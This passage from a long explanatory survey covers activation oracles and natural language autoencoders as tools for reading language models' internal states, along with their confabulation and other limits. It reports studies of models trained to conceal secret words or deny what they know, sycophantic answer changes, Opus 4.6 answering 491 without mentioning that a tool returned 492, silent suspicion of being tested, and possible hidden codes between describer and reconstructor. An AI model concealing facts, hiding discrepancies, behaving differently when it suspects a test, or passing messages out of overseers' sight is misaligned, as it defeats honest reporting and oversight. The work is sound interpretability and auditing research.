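In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about any activation, including questions unlike those it was trained on. Their oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with a small adapter added. It receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first three question marks are placeholders for three activations from layer 18.

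The oracle processes this prompt normally through its second layer. At each placeholder it then has an activation *r* of its own, to which the researchers add the activation *h* from the model under study:

*r′* = *r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *h* is (0, 20), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so *r′* is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An *h* of (0, 2) would give the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of *h* but not its length, which lets it accept activations of very different sizes. When the researchers replaced *r* with *h*, as LatentQA does, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

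The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle answers 64,000 questions from the LatentQA data.
- **Classification.** It answers 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is negative.
- **Context prediction.** It receives activations from one or more consecutive tokens and writes the words that came before or after them. There are 600,000 of these examples, and a developer can make more from any text.

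Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one GPU. The answers to all three kinds of question are in the original text or follow from it, so a model could learn the task by recovering the text from the activations and answering as a reader would. Christiano and colleagues describe this situation.

### Secret words and the effects of fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on information that isn't in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but never to write it. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, recorded its activations and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

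On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that type. It also did better on models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. On one of the three tasks, however, a black-box method, which has no access to activations, did better than the oracle.

Later results show that an oracle may have more information than it gives in its answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the secret-word test on four models. The oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they answered freely. When the researchers instead took the word to which each oracle gave the highest probability, out of 20 possible words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. An auditor needs a list of candidates to do this, so someone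 has to think of the answer first, as with a probe. Accuracy also depends on the layer. On one model, it fell to 6% when the activations came from halfway through its layers instead of three quarters of the way through.

An oracle can also help identify what further training changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. An AI investigator read the oracle's descriptions and questioned the models.

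The investigator scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier technique that needed separate tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the investigator identified the subject of the training, such as finance, but did not identify that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside the subject it was trained on. Still, an operator who learned that an update concerned finance would know where to test.

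### Answers through a list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show how the oracle arrived at it. In 2025, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce introduced predictive concept decoders to try to make part of this process visible. An encoder turns the activations into a short list of active concepts from a large learned set. A decoder receives only this list and the question, and writes the answer. Training adjusts both parts so that the decoder predicts the model's behaviour correctly. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't adapt the list to the answer the questioner wants.

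If such a decoder answered that the payment agent had noticed the missing yen test, the company could check the list of concepts behind the answer. A concept such as "currencies with no smaller unit" would support the answer. If the list contained only "rounding" and "unit tests", the yen must have come from the question or from the decoder's general knowledge. This check is only as reliable as the concepts' labels, which have the same weaknesses as labels for autoencoder features. The decoder is also a language model, and it can combine true concepts into a false sentence.

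### The effect of the question

The wording of a question can decide whether an oracle gives a useful answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo recorded activations in 16 runs as the model wrote this recommendation, and put three questions about them to an oracle:

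| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The activations were the same each time, and the text they came from already contained the answer. This is a small test on one model, but a developer who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the oracle could not read the recommendation.

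The closed question fails differently, because the oracle always picks an option. On activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answered "no" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, their yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.83. An operator who saw only the word "no" would have missed this.

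In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask the oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then ask again with the two options reversed. They average the difference in scores over both orders so that a preference for the last option cancels out.

An open question gives an oracle more room to make up an answer, and the oracle can draw on the question's own wording to do so. In the tests by Torrielli and colleagues, almost every wrong free-form answer named none of the 20 possible words. The oracles often wrote "secret", which they could have copied from the question, or "password", which was in some of the prompts. Similarly, if the company asks whether the agent noticed the missing yen test, an answer that mentions yen could simply be repeating the question.

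Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on tasks closer to an investigator's work. A judge model classed 49.4% of the answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. Asking for something specific did not help. When asked for the answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, the oracles produced 10 and 12 for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version, reports that the oracles confidently invent details when pushed to be specific.

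### Recovering the text instead of the state

Even a correct answer may be inferred from the text rather than from the model's internal states. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model mathematics problems in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. They found 54 neutral pieces of text, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in its reasoning about either version. The model's internal states differed between the two versions even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

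An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Some Chinese models avoid stating politically sensitive facts that they learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues hoped that an oracle could read these facts from the activations. The oracle produced some of them, but more readily when the researchers gave it no activations. It was a copy of the same model, and its extra training seems to have loosened the censorship.

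Despite these failures, oracles can read more than text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, and Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle trained on a misbehaving model becomes unreliable at detecting the same misbehaviour in other models.

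### Training against invention

Bauer and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. Many LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, which teaches an oracle to guess. To replace these questions, they had another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's words but answerable from the first part's activations. The new questions, activations from more layers and some smaller changes together raised the oracle's score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%, but they found that it still invented details frequently.

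They also tried preference training on pairs of better and worse outputs, but the results were unstable, partly because the judge model couldn't reliably tell good oracle answers from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having their verbalizer try to reconstruct the text that produced the activation instead of answering questions. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. Because the researchers have the original text, a judge can compare the reconstruction with it.

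For each activation, the verbalizer writes eight reconstructions, and each one gets a score:

*R* = 0.35*G* + 0.35*D* + 0.30*A*

*G* measures whether the reconstruction answers a question about the gist, and *D* does the same for a detail. *A* measures how well the reconstruction's names and numbers match the original's, and falls if the verbalizer leaves some out or adds false ones. Suppose the original contains five names and numbers. A reconstruction that gives the right gist (an awards ceremony), misses the detail and contains one correct name scores 0.45. Adding one invented name lowers the score only to 0.44.

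The researchers pair a high-scoring reconstruction *z*⁺ with a low-scoring one *z*⁻ and minimise

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log(*π*(*z*⁺) / *π*₀(*z*⁺)) − log(*π*(*z*⁻) / *π*₀(*z*⁻)) ] )

Here *π* is the probability that the verbalizer gives to a text, *π*₀ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls when *z*⁺ becomes more likely relative to *z*⁻ than it was under the frozen copy. Fine-tuning on only the better reconstructions helped very little.

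After several rounds, the average score for gist and detail on activations from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best other method. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 0.411 to 0.638, compared with 0.516. But the share of highly repetitive reconstructions for the Llama model also rose, from under 2% to 37%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on unfamiliar material, namely harmful requests and one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The results make it possible to separate the effect of preference training from the effect of reconstructing the text first:

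| Result | Three methods that answer directly | Reconstruction, before preference training | Reconstruction, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Gives the right name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Gives the age to within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% |
| Gives the right sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Identifies the intent of a harmful request | 54–66% | 64% | 77% |

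Invented names dropped steeply before preference training, which then slightly increased them. Preference training made the verbalizer better at reading a request's intent but less accurate about the patient's age and sex. A model with no information about the patient also got the sex right 70% of the time. A developer who used this verbalizer would therefore get a better idea of what a text is about, but should not rely on the details it reports.

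A more basic limit for operators is that all these scores measure how well the method recovers the text, which operators usually already have. The final answers are what a reader of the reconstructed text would conclude, so the design resembles a human simulator. A verbalizer trained this way could report an inference that the text does not state only if it appeared in the reconstruction, where the scoring would tend to count it as an error. Natural language autoencoders are trained with a different kind of reconstruction and aim to describe the activation itself.

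### Translator or simulator

The secret-word results rule out a pure human simulator, because the oracles' answers must depend on information that a reader of the text doesn't have. Torrielli and colleagues took activations from the last ten tokens of prompts such as "Hint me", and used the same prompts for all 20 words. Someone who saw only the prompt and the question couldn't tell which word the model was hiding, and could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles did much better.

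The results don't show that the oracles are direct translators. A mixed reporter could give the answer that the text suggests, and use the internal state only when the text suggests none. It would pass the secret-word test, because "Hint me" doesn't suggest any particular word. But in the vault and agent cases, it would repeat a person's mistaken belief, because the vault's camera shows a diamond and the agent's transcript shows 212 passing tests.

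To rule out a mixed reporter, researchers need cases where the text suggests a wrong answer and they know what the model represents. Tests for sycophancy come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Jakkli and colleagues used replies in which a model changed its answer to suit the user and then defended the new answer without mentioning the user's opinion. Their oracle separated these replies from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, well below the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues obtained on a similar task. The evidence is too limited to decide between a mixed reporter and a direct translator that is often wrong.

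This makes some answers more useful to the payment company than others. If the oracle answers that the agent overlooked yen, the company learns little, because an engineer who read the transcript would probably have guessed the same. An answer that the agent noticed that its tests left out yen would be a stronger lead, unless the oracle also gives that answer for an agent whose tests did include yen.

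## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without questions that have known answers. Activation oracles need such questions, and nobody has known answers about what a model represented internally but didn't write down. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. Another, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the payment agent's activation represents that no test covers yen, including this fact in the description should make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Training can then reward the verbalizer for including it, even if no person knew the activation represented it.

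*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented Anthropic's version. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method and published it in March 2026, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise

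*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the description, and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The vector *h̄* is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returned the average would have an FVE of 0. For example, if there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly but returns (0.6, 0.8) for (0, 1), the squared errors are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

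An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads ordinary texts cut off at random points and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

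Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. In the version for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is minus its reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average reward is −0.4, so the update makes the third description more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's descriptions close to the style of the warm start.

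For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy using the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. FVE compares vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

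### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt contained a statement that users could not see tool outputs, but also an instruction to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

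An operator couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had misread the result, distrusted it or decided to hide it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that stored answer. References to deception and an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

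An attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the stored answer influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The conclusion about deception has weaker support because it depends on earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and descriptions can leave things out.

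In another case, the descriptions suggested a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

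An activation oracle would have needed a question about Russian, and its answer could then have repeated the question's wording. A verbalizer gets the same neutral prompt every time, so a mention of Russian in its output is better evidence than the oracle's answer would have been. Not needing a specific question probably also helped in a test reported by Anthropic, in which an auditing agent found a model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with the verbalizer's descriptions and in under 3% without them.

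### Editing a description

The reconstructor can also turn a change of wording into a steering vector. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 tended to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

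Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

*h′* = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The subtraction removes most of what the two descriptions have in common, such as that the text is a poem. With a large enough *α*, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Haiku 3.5's when the autoencoder was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

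The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

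Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The result also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

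The weaker reading would often be enough for the payment company. If changing "the tests use only euros" to "the tests use euros and yen" in a description made the agent handle yen correctly, the company would know that the code depended on something close to the first statement, whether or not the agent believed it.

### Silent suspicion of a test

In the largest study of these descriptions, researchers examined how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that it does. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated a description for each. They then used a grader model to check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated, and flagged the transcript if at least one description showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader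 on 97% of them.

They applied this to sixteen evaluations, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its abilities. On ten of them, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from coding sessions inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Anthropic reports signs of silent awareness in 16% of cases.

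Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test. The researchers therefore used three manipulations that should raise or lower this belief:

- **Evaluations and real use.** They compared the sixteen evaluations with ordinary conversations and coding sessions, where they flagged few transcripts.
- **Steering.** They computed a direction from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that did not. On six evaluations, adding this direction raised the share of flagged transcripts, and subtracting it lowered the share.
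- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be noise.

These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, the researchers would flag about 5% of transcripts with 10 tokens, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. A score of 20% therefore does not mean that the model is 20% confident it is in a test, or that it believes so in a fifth of its runs.

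The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In one run of the blackmail scenario, a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's reasoning contained no such suspicion. But over many runs, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, and even those for tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model believed a situation was real.

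Šekrst and Geld argue that the manipulations show only that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. A state that represents artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would respond the same way. The steering experiment leaves the prompts unchanged, but it may not settle the question, because adding a "test" direction could lead the verbalizer to write about tests regardless of what the model believed. The Jacobian-lens experiment, in which deleting words such as "fictional" led to some blackmail attempts, is better evidence that such a state can affect behavior.

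Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be much simpler, but the model could draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and might not answer honestly. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect it to add fewer inferences of its own. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and the verbalizer can still guess because it is a full language model.

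### True themes and false details

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "Code that rounds refunds; the model is fitting it to the tests." The words about rounding may be nearly enough to rebuild the activation. If the words about the tests barely affect the reconstruction, training will do little to remove them when they are false. Šekrst and Geld point out that if those words do affect it, training rewards the verbalizer for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the words are true.

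The descriptions often contain false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about a person's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split descriptions from Opus 4.6 into separate claims about the input text and had Haiku 4.5 check each one. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details such as names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the text.

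Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and try to confirm anything important by another method. If "euro-only tests" appeared in the descriptions of eight of ten neighbouring tokens in the payment agent's transcript, it would deserve more attention than if it appeared in one. But these rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and nobody knows whether they hold equally well for claims about what the model was thinking.

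The reconstructor provides only a weak check on any single claim in a description. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, the error rose most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but related, and least when it was false and unrelated. The check is weak because the results varied so much.

False claims persisted through further training, even though training might be expected to remove them if they help less with reconstruction. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In three open models that Lek and colleagues trained with the same method, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of these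 claims could be true, because the source text would not support accurate claims about the model's own processing. The descriptions still carried a lot of information, since a judge model that read nothing else could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

The style and accuracy of the warm start matter too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner deliberately used implausible summaries for the warm start. After full training, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will get the truth from the descriptions.

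Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so any guess of length 1 by the reconstructor has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The correct description therefore doesn't increase the reward. Their Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor use the description to help remove it. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the noisy version gives some indication of whether it points right or left.

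On three open models, Flow-NLA kept similar gains in usefulness and lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%. Most claims were still unsupported, and this reward does not require them to be true either.

### A cause the descriptions left out

Denamganaï tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B whether descriptions reveal that a hint caused an answer. In some prompts, the hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In others, it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so a reader needs some information about the model's processing to tell them apart reliably.

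On one set of questions, a linear probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, so the activations contained relevant information. But none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint; they covered the question, its subject and the fact that the model was about to answer. The test covered two fairly small models at one token position, and descriptions from other positions or from Claude might do better.

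In another test, a judge model had to distinguish the true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. The descriptions closed about 12% of the gap between uninformed guessing and a perfect score for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript closed more than 90%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for checking these claims. As with the Jacobian lens, a description that leaves out yen is therefore weak evidence that the payment agent overlooked it.

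### Hidden codes, prose and cost

The reward does not require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code in which ordinary-looking sentences carry information that no human reader would notice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the information were in a code that depended on exact wording or order, these changes should have destroyed it. The FVE fell only a little, and this drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

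Denamganaï looked for private conventions between a describer and its reconstructor by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor trained for a different model. At picking out true accounts, Qwen's reconstructor did no better with Qwen's descriptions than Gemma's reconstructor did. Gemma's descriptions helped Gemma's reconstructor 12 percentage points more than they helped Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's describer and reconstructor share some conventions. This advantage reversed when the accounts were reworded, and Denamganaï could not explain why.

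The Claude autoencoders' writing became steadily worse during training because nothing in the reward favours clear prose. Operators would be reading text that is partly false and, more visibly, sometimes repetitive, contradictory or unfinished.

The computation required limits how much of a transcript a developer can read this way. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 50,000-token agent transcript at one layer would take about 25 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A developer would have to choose which parts of the payment agent's run to examine, and could miss when it read the tests.

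Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models, and people can try some of them on the website Neuronpedia.

### Describing the difference between two models

An autoencoder can also help show what changed when a provider updated a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) have the verbalizer describe the difference between the original and updated models' activations, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracle. The verbalizer was trained on whole activations, so it was not obvious that it could describe a difference.

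The first test used analogies in which all the activations came from the same model. If adding and subtracting activations corresponds to adding and subtracting meanings, then the description of "king" − "man" + "woman" should mention "queen". Across four open models and thousands of such analogies, the descriptions included the expected word 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never included the subtracted word.

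An autoencoder trained for the original model usually also worked on lightly retrained versions. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, where the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the new training. The original autoencoder was unusable for a version of Qwen that had received far more extensive training on code. After a major update, a developer would therefore need to check the reconstruction before relying on an old autoencoder.

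The researchers then used models trained to conceal a secret word, like those in the activation-oracle tests. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of these models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there do not depend on what the user writes, so an auditor could often find the word without designing a special question or having the model generate text. Some words, such as "book" and "song", also appeared in descriptions for models hiding something else. An auditor should therefore compare descriptions across several retrained models before concluding that a word is the secret one.

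Further reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, improved the results. On words not used in this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

The method did less well on three models trained to give bad advice, like those in the oracle tests. An AI investigator using the autoencoder's descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for working out what the training had changed, compared with 3.18 using an activation oracle and 3.55 using a method that combines the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering. An investigator that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

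The warm start caused part of the difficulty by teaching the verbalizer to open descriptions with a label for the text's genre and format. One description began "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Nearly every description had such a label, but only some mentioned the subject of the training, so the investigator mistook the labels for the main change. Someone comparing two versions of the payment agent could make the same mistake if every description began with "technical documentation style" and only a few mentioned untested currencies.

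## Tests of whether a report is true

Suppose the developer tells the payment company that the agent noticed that no test covers yen. Nobody can check this claim directly, because any method of reading the agent's internal state could itself be wrong. Researchers therefore test reporting methods on cases where they know the answer independently. They may have trained a secret into the model, the conversation may contain the answer, or they may have run the model with and without a suspected cause. A correct report on such a case is good evidence for the method only if it had no easier way to get the answer than reading the model's internal state.

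### What the text alone would give

One easier way is to answer from the text the model was processing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked for this using factual questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. For example, a model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations.

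On Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only baseline and a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA questions were each right 64% of the time, averaged over six kinds of question. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them contained the answer. On Ministral 8B, the baseline did better than both other methods. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer conveys anything beyond the input.

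Although the verbalizer never receives the input text, it may recover the text from the activations and answer as any reader would, without reporting how the model processed it. Li and colleagues tested whether this could work by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and again averaged 64%. This doesn't prove that the verbalizer works the same way, but its answers to these questions can't rule that out.

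To rule it out, researchers need facts that the model under study knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes were ones that a person's name might suggest. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third, they made up the attributes as well. The results for home country were:

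| What the model had learned | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled countries | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling reduced the verbalizer's accuracy from 72% to 3%. Its answers then matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had actually learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names rather than drawing on the model's knowledge. The researchers also trained the verbalizer on made-up facts that the model under study had never seen. A faithful verbalizer would have reported none of them, but this one gave the made-up answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

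These experiments used small models and fairly early methods. Activation oracles have since recovered secret words that no prompt contained, so verbalizers can convey privileged information. But a verbalizer's success on one test doesn't show where its answers come from on another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track how informative their autoencoders' descriptions were. They use these tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

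A newer benchmark, WorkspaceBench, tests whether a method can find an unstated intermediate step. If a model completes "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe", the method should find "iron". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word, but anyone who knows some chemistry can infer it. According to Denamganaï, a model given only the prompt was a strong competitor on this benchmark too. Natural language autoencoders found many of the steps, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

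### Why reconstruction cannot certify truth

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in test of their descriptions, which must be good enough to rebuild the activation. Denamganaï's proof shows why passing this test does not guarantee anything about what a reader will understand from the description.

Take a verbalizer that writes descriptions *z* and a reconstructor AR that rebuilds activations from them. Let *σ* be any rule that exchanges texts one for one. It might, for instance, exchange "the agent overlooked yen" and "the agent noticed that no test covers yen" wherever they occur. Now change the verbalizer so that it writes *σ*(*z*) instead of *z*, and change the reconstructor so that it first undoes the exchange:

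AR(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, so every score based on reconstruction is the same too. But the payment company reads the words in their ordinary sense, so it now gets the opposite message about yen. Because the original and altered pairs score the same, even the highest reconstruction score can't show which pair the company has.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs. Starting training from summaries in ordinary English makes a complete swap of meanings unlikely, and reconstruction and truth may well improve together. But the experiment that started from implausible summaries reached almost the same reconstruction score with far fewer plausible claims, so reconstruction and truth can also diverge in practice.

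### Telling a true account from a close false one

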